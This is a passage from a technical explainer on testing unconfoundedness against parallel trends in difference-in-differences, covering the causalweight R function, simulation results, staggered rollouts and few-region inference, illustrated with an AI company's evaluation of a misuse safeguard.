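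The covariates should also exclude February misuse and close proxies for it. If $X$ contains $Y_0$, the DiD side also compares accounts with the same past misuse. The two propensity scores are then identical, $\mu(X,Y_0) - Y_0$ equals $m(X)$, and theta is zero regardless of the data. Including a risk score that the company calculates from February's flags has nearly the same effect.

This seems to have happened in the June 2024 draft of *A Joint Test of Unconfoundedness and Common Trends*. Its analysis of the New Jersey minimum wage uses the number of full-time employees as the outcome and also lists it among the covariates. With ordinary regression, both effect estimates are −2.870, and theta is 0.000 with a standard error of 0.000. The reported p-value of 0.435 probably comes from dividing one rounding error by another, but it would be read as a pass.

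### Why earlier outcomes belong on one side only

If the company also has figures for December, matching accounts on both December and February makes unconfoundedness given lagged outcomes more plausible. For example, two accounts may both have 50 flags in February, but if one had 50 in December and the other had 10, February was probably unusually high for the second.

On the DiD side, the same December figures can do harm. Suppose the company chose accounts by their lasting level of misuse, so parallel trends hold without any adjustment, and suppose half of any spike survives from one measurement to the next. Compare two accounts that both had 50 flags in December:

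| | Usual level | December | February | April, no safeguard | Change from February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated account | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Untreated account | 40 | 50 | 45 | 42.5 | −2.5 |

The untreated account reached 50 only because of a spike, which is still fading between February and April. Matching on December therefore makes the trends differ by 2.5 flags, and the safeguard looks that much less effective than it is. Huber and Oeß describe this as M-bias, in which adjusting for a variable creates a relationship that wasn't there before.

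Their job-training example follows this advice for 1974 earnings, which enter $\mu$ and $p$ but not $m$ and $\pi$. They are less strict about employment status in 1974 and 1975, which enters all four functions. Someone without a job has no wages, so employment status in 1975 partly reveals 1975 earnings, which are the pre-period outcome.

### The software

Bodory, Huber and Kueck (2026), in *causalweight*, a package for the statistical language R, provide the test as a function called `paneltestDML`. With the defaults written out, the call is:

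```r
library(causalweight)

result <- paneltestDML(
  y1 = april,        # misuse after the safeguard
  y0 = february,     # misuse before it
  d  = treated,      # 1 = has the safeguard, 0 = does not
  x  = covariates,   # measured in February or earlier
  trim = 0.05, MLmethod = "lasso", k = 4
)
```

These defaults are from the June 2026 manual for version 1.1.5, and they have changed before. R Project's *paneltestDML*, the help page for version 1.1.1, lists three folds and trimming at 0.01. It also describes `y1` and `y0` as potential outcomes for the treated and the non-treated, which would lead a reader to supply the wrong data. Bodory and colleagues published the current version, 1.1.6, on 25 September 2026. It no longer depends on SuperLearner, the package that earlier versions used to fit the learners, so identical settings may give slightly different numbers. `args(paneltestDML)`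 shows the defaults of the installed version.

| Output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `est`, `se`, `pval` | Theta, its standard error and the p-value |
| `ATETdid`, `seATETdid` | The DiD estimate of the effect and its standard error |
| `ATETselobs`, `seATETselobs` | The lagged-outcome estimate and its standard error |
| `pscore.x`, `pscore.xy0` | Propensity scores without and with past misuse |
| `ntrimmed` | The number of units dropped |

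The first thing to check is `ntrimmed`. According to the manual, the function by default drops observations with scores below 0.05 or above 0.95. If a company has given a safeguard to 2% of its accounts, most scores are below 0.05, so the default would discard most of the data, including treated accounts. Lowering `trim` would keep more accounts, but it also raises the upper limit and lets in very large weights. A better fix is to keep all the treated accounts and a random sample of the untreated ones. With 2,000 treated and 6,000 untreated accounts, the average score is 0.25. Sampling multiplies all the odds by roughly the same factor, and normalising removes that factor.

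The p-value comes from `est` and `se`. Checking whether the confidence intervals of the two effect estimates overlap can miss a significant difference, because the estimates share most of their data and their errors partly cancel in the difference. In Huber and Oeß's data on Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, the ensemble learner's estimates of the effect on a four-point health scale are −0.091 with DiD (standard error 0.024) and −0.030 with lagged-outcome adjustment (standard error 0.018). The 95% intervals overlap, but the standard error of theta is only 0.017, and the test rejects with a p-value of 0.001.

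The function has a single argument for covariates, which go into all four models. December misuse therefore can't enter one side only, and neither can the square of February misuse, which would otherwise help lasso to fit a curve. An evaluator who needs either can call another function in the package, `ATETDML`, once for each side:

```r
lagged <- ATETDML(y = april, d = treated,
                  x = cbind(covariates, february, december), trim = 0)
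did    <- ATETDML(y = april - february, d = treated,
                  x = covariates, trim = 0)
```

The code in *R/ATETDML.R* shuffles the data with a fixed random seed, so both calls use the same folds. With `trim = 0`, both return predictions for every unit in the original order. The evaluator can then trim the same units from both sets of predictions and calculate each unit's contribution, theta, and theta's standard error. Because the seed is fixed, rerunning the code gives the same answer, and trying another split requires reordering the rows.

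### Settle the choices first

In the job-training data, the p-value ranges from 0.07 with the ensemble to 0.96 with ordinary regression. An evaluator who tries every learner, two trimming limits and several sets of covariates can probably find a version that passes. The evaluator should therefore write down the covariates, learner, number of folds, trimming limit, number of splits and package version before running the test, and say which variations were added later.

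Since theta doesn't use the treated accounts' April figures, the evaluator can also run the test without seeing them. `paneltestDML` requires an April figure for every account, but a colleague can replace the treated accounts' April figures with their February ones. `est`, `se` and `pval` should stay the same apart from rounding, but the two effect estimates are meaningless until the colleague puts the real figures back.

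## How often the test is right in simulations and real data

In a simulation, researchers generate the data, so they know whether parallel trends and unconfoundedness hold and can count the test's mistakes. At the usual 5% level, the test should reject in 5% of simulated datasets when both assumptions hold. Its power, ideally close to 100%, is the share of datasets in which it rejects when at least one assumption fails. With real data, nobody knows the right answer unless an experiment supplies it.

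### Parallel trends that the test rejects

The version of *A Joint Test of Unconfoundedness and Common Trends* that Huber wrote alone in 2024 includes a simulation with 200 covariates $X$ and either 1,000 or 4,000 units. Each unit has a lasting level $U$, passing shocks $V_0$ and $V_1$, and a hidden factor $Q$ that influences whether it gets treated:

$$\begin{aligned}
Y_0 &= U + k_V V_0, \\
D &= 1 \text{ if } X'\beta + U + Q > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \\
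Y_1 &= 1 + D + X'\beta + (1+k_U)\,U - k_Q\,Q + V_1.
\end{aligned}$$

The true effect of treatment is 1. The covariates influence both treatment and the later outcome, so the analyst has to adjust for them. Each scenario sets at most one of the multipliers $k$ to 0.5 and leaves the others at zero. Huber generated 1,000 datasets for each combination of scenario and sample size and ran the test on them using lasso and two folds.

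| Scenario | Parallel trends | Rejections, 1,000 units | Rejections, 4,000 units | Average theta, 4,000 units | Error of DiD, 4,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All multipliers zero | Hold | 10% | 6% | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Lasting differences grow ($k_U = 0.5$) | Fail | 99% | 100% | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Hidden factor changes the trend ($k_Q = 0.5$) | Fail | 39% | 99% | 0.26 | −0.57 |
| Passing shock before treatment ($k_V = 0.5$) | Hold | 92% | 100% | −0.32 | 0.06 |

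With all multipliers at zero, the test rejects too often in the smaller samples. Its standard error averages 0.08 in those samples, while theta's standard deviation across datasets is 0.10. At 4,000 units the test rejects 6% of the time, which can't be clearly distinguished from 5% with 1,000 datasets.

The test does best when lasting differences grow. In that scenario $Y_0$ equals $U$, so units with the same pre-period outcome have the same lasting level. Adjusting for the lagged outcome is therefore correct, and theta captures nearly all of the error in DiD.

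The hidden factor is harder to detect, and with 1,000 units the test misses it in 61% of datasets. Units with a high $Q$ are more likely to be treated, and $Q$ also lowers their later outcome, so the DiD estimate is 0.57 too low. Among the controls, units with a high lasting level tend to have a low $Q$, since otherwise they would probably have been treated. Controls that start high therefore rise more than the others, and theta is positive. Subtracting theta from the DiD estimate to correct it would increase the error from −0.57 to −0.83.

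In the last scenario, parallel trends hold and DiD is nearly right, yet the test rejects in 92% of the smaller datasets and all of the larger ones. Huber added only a temporary shock that accounts for a fifth of the variance of the pre-period outcome, which is enough for regression to the mean to separate the matched controls from the rest. Rejection is correct for a joint test because unconfoundedness fails. But an evaluator who concluded from it that DiD is wrong would be mistaken almost every time, and collecting more data would make this mistake more frequent.

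The scenario in which the test behaves well has no passing shocks at all in the pre-period outcome. Real misuse counts always have some.

### Five learners

The June 2024 draft by Huber and Oeß has a second simulation, with 100 covariates and again 1,000 datasets per setting:

$$\begin{aligned}
Y_0 &= U + V_0, \\
D &= 1 \text{ if } X'\beta + \gamma U + \delta Y_0 + Q > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \\
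Y_1 &= D + X'\beta + U + V_1.
\end{aligned}$$

Temporary shocks now make up half the variance of the pre-period outcome and disappear by the later period. With $\gamma = \delta = 0$, both assumptions hold. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.25 makes treatment depend on the lasting level, which violates unconfoundedness only. Setting $\delta$ to 0.25 instead makes treatment depend on the pre-period outcome, which violates parallel trends only.

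Huber and Oeß compare ordinary regression (linear for outcomes, logistic for propensity scores), lasso, random forests, support vector machines and an ensemble of the last three. The table leaves out support vector machines, whose false rejection rates are 5.2% and 6.1%. The true effect is again 1, so an error of 0.50 means the estimate is 50% too high.

| What holds | Learner | Rejections, 1,000 units | Rejections, 4,000 units | Error of lagged-outcome estimate, 4,000 units | Error of DiD, 4,000 units |
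|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions | Ordinary regression | 6.0% | 6.4% | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| | Lasso | 10.7% | 7.5% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| | Random forests | 9.0% | 12.0% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| | Ensemble | 14.8% | 15.7% | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Parallel trends only | Ordinary regression | 32.5% | 97.5% | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| | Lasso | 65.4% | 99.2% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| | Random forests | 87.7% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
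| | Ensemble | 52.8% | 98.6% | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Unconfoundedness only | Ordinary regression | 55.9% | 100% | 0.00 | −0.41 |
| | Lasso | 95.0% | 100% | 0.04 | −0.37 |
| | Random forests | 100% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| | Ensemble | 92.7% | 100% | 0.05 | −0.34 |

The ensemble rejects about 15% of the time when both assumptions hold, three times as often as it should, and quadrupling the sample doesn't help. The draft's text gives the range at 4,000 units as 6–12%, but that omits the ensemble. The ensemble's standard errors are too small, averaging 0.039 at 4,000 units, while theta has a standard deviation of 0.052 across datasets. That alone would produce a false rejection rate of about 14%, and a slight upward bias in theta accounts for most of the rest. An evaluator who uses the ensemble should therefore be wary of a p-value of 0.03. Increasing the standard errors by a third would roughly fix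 the test in this simulation, though other data might need a different correction.

Lasso's standard errors improve with sample size. Ordinary regression has nearly the right false rejection rate throughout, but with 1,000 units and 100 covariates its estimate of theta is almost twice as noisy as lasso's, so it finds far fewer violations. Ordinary regression also has an unusual advantage in these simulations because Huber and Oeß generated the outcomes from a linear formula.

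The test appears better at finding violations of parallel trends than violations of unconfoundedness. This is mostly because the baseline gap, the difference in pre-period outcomes between treated and untreated units with the same covariates, is larger when parallel trends fail. A larger gap is easier to detect, whichever assumption fails. Half of the gap fades in this simulation, so theta is about minus half the gap. With ordinary regression, theta averages −0.22 when only parallel trends hold and −0.41 when only unconfoundedness holds, so the gaps are about 0.44 and 0.82, or 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations of the pre-period outcome.

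### Two estimates can agree and both be wrong

When both assumptions hold and the sample has 4,000 units, both methods estimate an effect of about 1.5 with random forests, although the true effect is 1. The test rejects in only 12% of these datasets.

A forest splits the units on one covariate at a time, so it is inefficient at capturing the sum of many small linear effects. With no adjustment for covariates, both estimates would be about 1.3 too high, so the forests removed only around 60% of the confounding. The covariates don't affect the pre-period outcome in this simulation, so subtracting that outcome doesn't help DiD, and matching on it doesn't help lagged-outcome adjustment. Both estimates keep the same error, which cancels in theta because theta is the difference between them.

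The leftover error can even make a bad method look good. When parallel trends fail, DiD has an error of −0.37 with lasso but only 0.13 with random forests, because the forests' failure to adjust for the covariates pushes the estimate up and offsets the downward error from the violation of parallel trends.

Comparing learners can expose this problem even when comparing methods doesn't. Lasso and random forests both give a theta close to zero, but their effect estimates differ by about 0.5. An evaluator should compare both effect estimates across at least two learners, even if every version of the test passes. If the estimates differ more between learners than between the two methods, the adjustment for covariates is the first thing to fix.

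### The missing scenario

When both assumptions hold in Huber and Oeß's simulation, treatment depends only on chance and on covariates that are unrelated to the pre-period outcome, so there is no baseline gap. As the developer accounts showed, theta is then zero whatever happens to the treated units. The false rejection rates in the table show whether the standard errors are accurate, but the test couldn't have detected a violation in this setting.

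Huber's simulation has a baseline gap when both assumptions hold, but only because the pre-period outcome contains no temporary shocks. Neither simulation covers units that differ at baseline, experience shocks and still satisfy both assumptions. The theory in the June draft includes such a case, in which the pre-period outcome determines treatment and shocks carry over in full, as in a random walk.

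An evaluator can easily simulate this case by taking the actual February figures and covariates, assigning treatment with a probability that rises with February misuse, and creating each April figure by adding a common trend and random noise to the February one. The simulation should use the same sample size, treated share and trimming limit as the real analysis. If the test rejects in many more than 5% of the simulated datasets, its p-values for the real rollout are too small.

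Both published simulations trim only units with propensity scores of 0.99 or more, but the software has since used other defaults. Ma, Sant’Anna and colleagues (2026) show in *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* that trimming reduces variance but removes double robustness, and they propose a bias correction that restores it. The simulated error rates may not apply with heavy trimming and no correction.

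### A rejection that disappeared

The job-training data that Robert LaLonde assembled in 1986 are well suited to trying the test because an experiment gives the true effect. Huber and Oeß compare 185 participants in a US programme with 2,490 people from a household survey, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. Their outcome is earnings in 1978, and their pre-period is 1975. Ghanem and colleagues use a different comparison group of 15,992 people.

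Huber's version of the paper reports a theta of $991 with a standard error of $311, so the test rejects with a p-value of about 0.001. In the June draft, the test does not reject at the 5% level with any learner. The p-values range from 0.07 for the ensemble to 0.96 for ordinary regression. If the ensemble's standard error is too small by as much as in the simulation, its p-value should be closer to 0.17.

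The most important change in the specification between the versions is how it handles 1974 earnings. Huber's formula uses one set of covariates for both estimates, so any earlier earnings in that set would affect DiD as well as lagged-outcome adjustment. Huber and Oeß use separate sets and include 1974 earnings only in the lagged-outcome adjustment. They base this choice on *Should We Combine Difference In Differences with Conditioning on Pre-Treatment Outcomes?* (Chabé-Ferret, 2017), which shows that combining the two can increase the bias of DiD. The paper rejects the common argument that the combination removes both lasting and temporary confounders.

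Park and Sasaki (2026), in *Choosing A Headline Estimand from Matching, DID, and Hybrid Designs*, treat DiD among units with the same earlier outcome as a separate, hybrid method with its own assumption. In their terms, if an evaluator includes 1974 earnings on both sides, the test compares lagged-outcome adjustment with the hybrid, so its result applies to the hybrid rather than to ordinary DiD.

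Putting 1974 earnings only on the lagged-outcome side is the better choice if the evaluator plans to report ordinary DiD. The p-value still varies widely between learners, because there are only 185 treated people and they earned far less beforehand than most of the controls. The result therefore depends heavily on how each learner predicts the earnings of the few comparable controls. An evaluator who had run only ordinary regression would have reported almost perfect agreement.

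DiD itself is just as sensitive in these data. With the larger comparison group, the simple DiD estimate is about twice the experiment's $1,794. *Covariates in Difference-in-Differences* (Mendez, 2026) reports that using covariates to model the earnings trend and the propensity score lowers the estimates to between $1,711 and $1,993. Rejecting the simple version would have been correct, but not a reason to give up on DiD with covariates.

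### Job Corps, restaurants and smokers

Both of Huber and Oeß's rejections come from Job Corps, where the treatment is taking part in one of the programme's educational courses. The outcomes are general health and the proportion of weeks employed. The employment sample has 9,240 young people, 6,574 of whom were treated, so the test has plenty of power.

The health rejection doesn't depend on the ensemble's small standard errors. If theta's standard error were a third larger, theta would still be about 2.7 standard errors from zero.

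However, both outcomes have a minimum and a maximum, which pull them towards the middle as happens with yes-or-no misuse flags. With a baseline gap and thousands of people, the test was therefore likely to reject parallel trends even if they held.

The test doesn't reject parallel trends in the New Jersey minimum wage data (265 treated restaurants and 69 controls), but this result isn't evidence for the assumption because the covariates include the outcome.

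The smoking data cover 1,566 smokers, 403 of whom quit, over about ten years. Huber and Oeß adjust for 47 covariates and estimate how much weight the quitters gained because they quit.

| Learner | Lagged-outcome estimate (kg) | DiD estimate (kg) | Theta (standard error) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 3.11 | 2.98 | −0.13 (0.11) | 0.26 |
| Lasso | 3.23 | 3.08 | −0.15 (0.11) | 0.16 |
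| Ordinary regression | 2.80 | 2.71 | −0.09 (0.10) | 0.35 |
| Random forests | 2.89 | 2.79 | −0.11 (0.55) | 0.85 |

With the ensemble, the 95% confidence interval for theta runs from about −0.34 to +0.09 kg, so the two methods are unlikely to differ by half a kilogram. This is reassuring for an effect of around 3 kg. Random forests give nearly the same theta, but the standard error is five times as large, and the interval runs from about −1.2 to +1.0 kg. The test passes with the highest p-value in the table, yet the interval includes a difference a third the size of the effect.

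Changing the learner moves the lagged-outcome estimate by up to 0.43 kg, while switching between the two methods moves it by at most 0.15 kg. The result is weaker evidence that the covariates account for the confounding than Huber and Oeß take it to be. If people who quit also took up other habits that changed their weight, both estimates could be wrong by the same amount, and theta would still be near zero.

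So far the evidence on the test's error rates comes from its authors. EconPapers' *Details about Martin Huber*, last updated in November 2026, lists four citations of the working paper. Huber has since applied related tests to cigarette sales in 46 US states over 30 years and found a substantial gap between methods. But those tests compare treatment changes with treatment levels, and the panel is far longer than one for a new safeguard would be.

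Park and Sasaki provide independent evidence on how DiD and matching estimates compare, but not on the test's error rates. In several job-training and education datasets, matching on past outcomes tends to give lower estimates than DiD. They show that matching gives the lower estimate if treated units would have done worse than the controls even without treatment and outcomes don't diverge over time. The DiD estimate minus the matching estimate is then positive, like Huber's difference of $991.

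They also simulate three settings based on the job-training data, each favouring a different method. The settings match on key features of the observed data, so a researcher could hardly tell from the data which method was right. This is a problem for any test that uses only those data. If theta is about the same in a setting where DiD is right and one where matching is right, the test will reject about equally often in both.

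### How many units the test needs

In both simulations, about half the units are treated. With lasso and 1,000 units, the test detects a baseline gap of 0.6 standard deviations in 95% of datasets if half the gap fades. For a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, power is 65% with 1,000 units and 99% with 4,000. About 1,400 units would give the conventional 80%. Halving the gap again, to 0.15 standard deviations, halves theta, so the test would need roughly four times as many units for 80% power, or between 5,000 and 6,000.

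The test has 80% power at the 5% level when theta is about 2.8 standard errors, so readers can use the standard error to judge how informative a pass is. If the developer accounts had given a standard error of 1.5 flags, the test would have had 80% power only for differences of 4.2 flags or more. It could then have passed despite a difference that was sizeable relative to the DiD estimate of −11.

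The test can have low power even when the total number of units is large, if few of them are treated. Suppose a company gives a safeguard to 40 accounts, the baseline gap is 0.3 standard deviations and half of it fades. Even with unlimited controls and no covariates, chance differences among the 40 accounts would keep the test's power at about 50%.

For a handful of regions, the slope-times-gap formula gives a rough idea of the power. If $b$ is the slope among the controls and $g$ is the baseline gap, then

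$$\text{SE}(\theta)^2 \approx g^2\,\text{SE}(b)^2 + b^2\,\text{SE}(g)^2.$$

Consider an example with fifteen treated regions and twenty-five controls, where misuse is measured in standard deviations. As before, half the variance comes from temporary shocks that are gone by April, so $b = -0.5$. The standard errors are then about 0.17 for the slope and 0.33 for the gap. With a large gap of 1, theta is −0.5 with a standard error of 0.24, and the test's power is about 55%. With a gap of 0.3, the power is about 15%.

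Both simulations draw every unit independently, so their results apply to rollouts that assign accounts, or small groups of accounts, one by one. If the company switches on a safeguard for whole countries, the test may have less power with 4,000 accounts from six countries than with the forty regions.

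## Running the test when safeguards arrive in waves

Companies often roll out a safeguard in more than two steps, so some regions wait one month for it and others wait three. *A Joint Test of Unconfoundedness and Common Trends* covers only two periods and one start date, and there appears to be no published version for several waves. The extension below is therefore a proposal rather than an established method, and nobody has simulated its error rates. Its components are standard, however. Park and Sasaki show that DiD and matching on past outcomes can both be applied to staggered rollouts one wave at a time, and theta is the difference between those two estimates.

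### One theta for each wave

For each wave, the evaluator takes the last period before its rollout, the first period after it, and the units that have no safeguard in either. Let $G$ be the first period in which a unit has the safeguard. For the wave that starts in period $g$,

$$\begin{aligned}
c_g(y) &= E[Y_g - Y_{g-1} \mid Y_{g-1} = y,\ G > g], \\
\theta_g &= E[c_g(Y_{g-1}) \mid G = g] - E[c_g(Y_{g-1}) \mid G > g].
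\end{aligned}$$

This is the earlier formula with new dates. The units with $G > g$ are the not-yet-treated units, which serve as controls until they get the safeguard, and any units that never get it.

Suppose a company turns on a misuse filter for three equal-sized groups of developer accounts, one group at the start of each month from March to May. Among the controls, the change in misuse is linear in past misuse, so theta is the slope times the baseline gap.

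| Wave | Before and after | Controls | Average flags before (wave, controls) | Slope among controls | Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February, March | Waves 2 and 3 | 34, 22 | −0.25 | −3 |
| 2 | March, April | Wave 3 | 28, 20 | −0.25 | −2 |
| 3 | April, May | None | – | – | – |

The third wave has no theta because every account has the filter in May. It has no DiD estimate either, and data from June and July would not produce one. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues, 2026) works through the same layout with three regions and four periods, in which the last region is useful only as a control for the other two. To evaluate the third wave, the company would have to leave some accounts without the filter for longer.

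Some software may fill in these missing comparisons by extrapolating from other waves. The estimator in *A Fixed-Effects Causal Forest for Staggered Adoption* (2026) marks them as dropped instead, which is safer. The evaluator should also tell readers that the tests cover two thirds of the treated accounts.

To combine the waves, the evaluator can average their thetas, weighting each by its number of treated accounts. Here that gives (−3 − 2)/2 = −2.5. If the evaluator averages the effect estimates with the same weights, the combined theta equals the combined DiD estimate minus the combined lagged-outcome estimate.

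Many safeguards take time to work, but estimating their later effects can introduce bias. If the analyst uses wave 1's misuse in April, the controls must stay untreated through April, which leaves only wave 3. Suppose the company chose wave 2 in late March by picking the accounts whose misuse had just spiked. Wave 3 then consists of accounts that had a calm March, and if spikes last more than a month, these accounts will have less misuse in April than the original controls would have had. The filter would look less effective than it is. *Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends* (2026) warns about this problem, which arises when the rollout order responds to changing conditions and the analyst has to drop units treated in between. Using the first period after each rollout avoids it, provided no other wave starts in the meantime. However, a small theta for the first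 month doesn't show that an effect estimate three months after rollout is reliable.

### Why one pooled regression can mislead

Until a few years ago, most researchers would have analysed all the waves in a single regression:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \phi_t + \beta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

The region levels $\alpha_i$ and period shifts $\phi_t$ are as before, and $D_{it}$ is 1 when region $i$ has the safeguard in period $t$. The coefficient $\beta$ is supposed to be the safeguard's effect.

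Suppose misuse in two regions would have stayed constant without a filter. The filter lowers misuse by 4 in its first month and by 16 in its second, perhaps because the company gradually bans the repeat offenders it finds.

| | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A, filter from March | 50 | 46 | 34 |
| Region B, filter from April | 30 | 30 | 26 |

With this layout, $\beta$ is the average of two DiD comparisons:

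$$\begin{aligned}
\beta &= \tfrac12\big[(46-50)-(30-30)\big] + \tfrac12\big[(26-30)-(34-46)\big] \\
&= \tfrac12(-4) + \tfrac12(+8) = +2.
\end{aligned}$$

The filter reduced misuse in every region and month in which it was on, yet the regression estimates an increase of 2. The first comparison is fine, but the second uses region A as a control for region B, although A already has the filter in both months. A's misuse is still falling because of the filter, and the regression treats that fall as the trend B would have followed without the filter. Karim and colleagues call this a forbidden comparison. Of the three effects in the table, A's large effect in April gets a weight of −½.

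If the filter had lowered misuse by 4 in every month, both comparisons and the regression would have given −4. The problem arises when effects differ between waves or change over time. Most safeguards probably have such effects, because users learn to evade them and companies keep adjusting them.

Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each wave and period. They compare a wave's change since its last pre-rollout period with the change among units that are still untreated, then average the results with weights the analyst chooses. In the example, this gives −4 for region A in March and no estimate for April, when every region has the filter. The wave-by-wave thetas above also use only still-untreated units as controls. If the controls included already-treated accounts, $c(y)$ would include the effects of the safeguard, and a rejection might only mean that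 the filter works better on heavy misusers.

Companies also loosen, tighten and sometimes switch off safeguards after launch. Such changes are common in other settings too. In *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects*, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2024) reviewed the 100 most-cited papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2015 to 2019. Of the 26 that used a pooled regression of this kind, only four had a treatment that was simply switched on and left on. Their estimator compares each region with regions that started with the same treatment and have not yet changed it. If the company tightens a filter in wave 1 after six weeks, the estimate then measures the effect of the whole sequence, including the tightening, rather than that of the original filter.

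### Testing several waves at once

Each additional wave adds another chance of a false rejection. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is 23%, and with ten it is 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of waves tested.

Suppose the standard errors for the two thetas above are 1.4 and 1.5. The first ratio is −3/1.4 = −2.14, with a p-value of 0.03, and the second is −2/1.5 = −1.33, with a p-value of 0.18. Neither p-value is below the corrected threshold of 0.025, so the test doesn't reject for either wave. But the average theta of −2.5 has a standard error of about 1.03 if the two estimates are uncorrelated, which gives a p-value of 0.015. Averaging helps here because both thetas have the same sign.

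If the second theta had been +2, the average would have been −0.5 and the combined test would have passed easily. A joint test adds up the squared ratios, so signs don't matter. It gives 2.14² + 1.33² = 6.4 in both cases, with a p-value of 0.04. I would make the average the main test if the company used one rule for all waves, and the joint test if it used different rules. The evaluator has to choose between them before seeing the thetas.

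The errors are usually correlated because both tests use wave 3 as a control and include its March figures. An unusually high March figure raises the change in the first comparison and lowers it in the second. Callaway and Sant'Anna handle the same issue for effect estimates with a bootstrap that perturbs all the estimates together. It produces confidence bands that cover the whole set of effects with 95% probability, and the same approach should work for a set of thetas.

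A result for one wave also provides little evidence about another wave that the company chose differently. If the first wave went to the regions with the worst outcomes and the second to regions with a new legal requirement, regression to the mean could bias the first DiD estimate but not the second. Later waves do have the advantage of extra pre-periods.

### When the safeguard covers a whole region

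So far the example has assumed that the company assigned accounts one by one. Most staged rollouts instead switch on a safeguard for everyone in a region, which creates a much more serious problem than staggered dates do.

Suppose that in March a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, becomes popular in the one country that makes up wave 1 and adds 8 flags to its average. DiD and lagged-outcome adjustment both understate the filter's benefit by 8 flags. Theta doesn't respond to this or to any other event that reaches only treated units, such as a new law or an election in that country. Matching accounts more closely would not help, since no control account is in the country.

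Events in control regions do affect theta, but they can make it misleading. Among the original developer accounts, high-misuse accounts are 20% of the controls and 60% of the matched controls. If one control region contains half of the high-misuse controls and an eighth of the low-misuse ones, it has 20% of all controls but 35% of the weight among the matched controls. An election there that raises misuse by 6 flags per account would raise theta by 0.35 × 6 − 0.20 × 6 = 0.9. With thousands of accounts, this could be enough to cause or prevent a rejection, even though the election has nothing to do with how the treated regions would have changed.

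Regional events also mean that accounts in the same region move together, so each additional account adds less information. If a region has $m$ accounts and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, the variance of an average is larger than it would be with independent accounts by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 20 regions of 2,000 accounts each and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 1 + 1,999 × 0.01, or about 21, so the 40,000 accounts carry as much information as about 1,900 independent ones. Standard errors that ignore the correlation are too small by a factor of $\sqrt{21}$, or about 4.6. Doubling the number of accounts in those regions to 80,000 raises the equivalent number only to about 1,950. The limit with 20 regions is 20/0.01 = 2,000, however many accounts they contain, and adding 20 more regions would double that limit to 4,000.

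A correlation of 0.01 is easy to overlook. It means that shocks shared by a whole region have a standard deviation about a tenth that of a single account's misuse. The relevant correlation is between *changes* in misuse, because DiD subtracts lasting differences between regions.

*A Joint Test of Unconfoundedness and Common Trends* assumes independent units, but the 334 restaurants in its minimum wage example are in only two states. Anything else that happened in New Jersey that year would have affected all of the treated restaurants at once. A standard error calculated as if the restaurants were independent reflects differences between restaurants but doesn't account for these shared effects.

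### Standard errors with few regions

The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by region, which allows any correlation between accounts in the same region. This still assumes that regions are independent of each other, as de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using did_multiplegt_dyn to Estimate Event-Study Effects in Complex Designs*. A scam that spreads from one country to its neighbours would violate this assumption.

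Clustering also needs many regions, especially treated ones. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) simulates a treatment that has no effect, with 100 control units. A standard test at the 5% level rejects 84% of the time with one treated unit, 35% with two and 15% with five. With one treated unit, the treated average fits the data perfectly, so the standard error formula includes no noise from the treated side. The problem depends on the number of treated units, not their share of the total.

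Karim and colleagues find the same problem in staggered rollouts. They took real earnings data from US states, pretended that some states had passed a law in year 4 and others in year 6, and applied Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator. With one state in each wave, the default standard errors led to false rejections 30–40% of the time. With three states in each wave and 16 states in total, the rate was still 12%.

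They recommend the cluster jackknife, which leaves out one region at a time and recalculates the estimate. For theta with $H$ regions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\hat\theta) = \sqrt{\frac{H-1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\hat\theta^{(-h)} - \hat\theta\big)^2},$$

where $\hat\theta^{(-h)}$ is the estimate without region $h$. In their simulation, the jackknife brings the false rejection rate down to 9–16% with one state per wave and to about 5% with three states per wave out of 16. If a wave has only one region, leaving it out removes that wave's theta altogether and changes the weights of the others, so the jackknife may be a poor guide.

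The individual leave-one-out estimates are often more informative than the standard error. In a study of minimum wages and teenage employment across 29 states, Karim and colleagues get an effect of −0.049 with a default standard error of 0.017, which looks highly significant. The jackknife standard error is 0.196. Nearly all of the difference comes from Indiana, a control state, because leaving it out changes the estimate to +0.148.

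The effect estimate can be imprecise even when theta is precise. With one treated region and thirty controls, an evaluator may learn a lot about how misuse in the controls changes with its past level. But the DiD estimate also depends on whatever happened in the one treated region, which theta leaves out.

### What five regions can still show

Suppose a company has five regions and turns on its filter in two of them. Average misuse changes by −8 and −5 in the treated regions and by +1, +2 and +6 in the others, so the DiD estimate is −6.5 − 3 = −9.5.

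One option is a t-test that treats the five regional changes as the whole dataset. If the changes are normally distributed and equally variable in both groups, the standard error is 2.3 and the test has three degrees of freedom. To be significant at the 5% level, the ratio of the estimate to its standard error must then exceed 3.18 in absolute value, instead of 1.96. The ratio here is −4.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.025 and a 95% confidence interval from −16.7 to −2.3. The test can therefore detect a large effect with five regions, but it assumes normality, which can't be checked with so few observations.

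A permutation test doesn't assume normality. It recalculates the estimate for every way of choosing two regions out of five and counts how often the result is at least as large as the actual estimate. There are only ten ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1, its value here. Alvarez and colleagues give similar limits for other cases. With one treated region and N controls, the p-value can't fall below 1/(N + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs about 20 controls. A test that flips the signs of the treated regions' estimates needs at least six treated regions at the 5% level and five at the 10% level.

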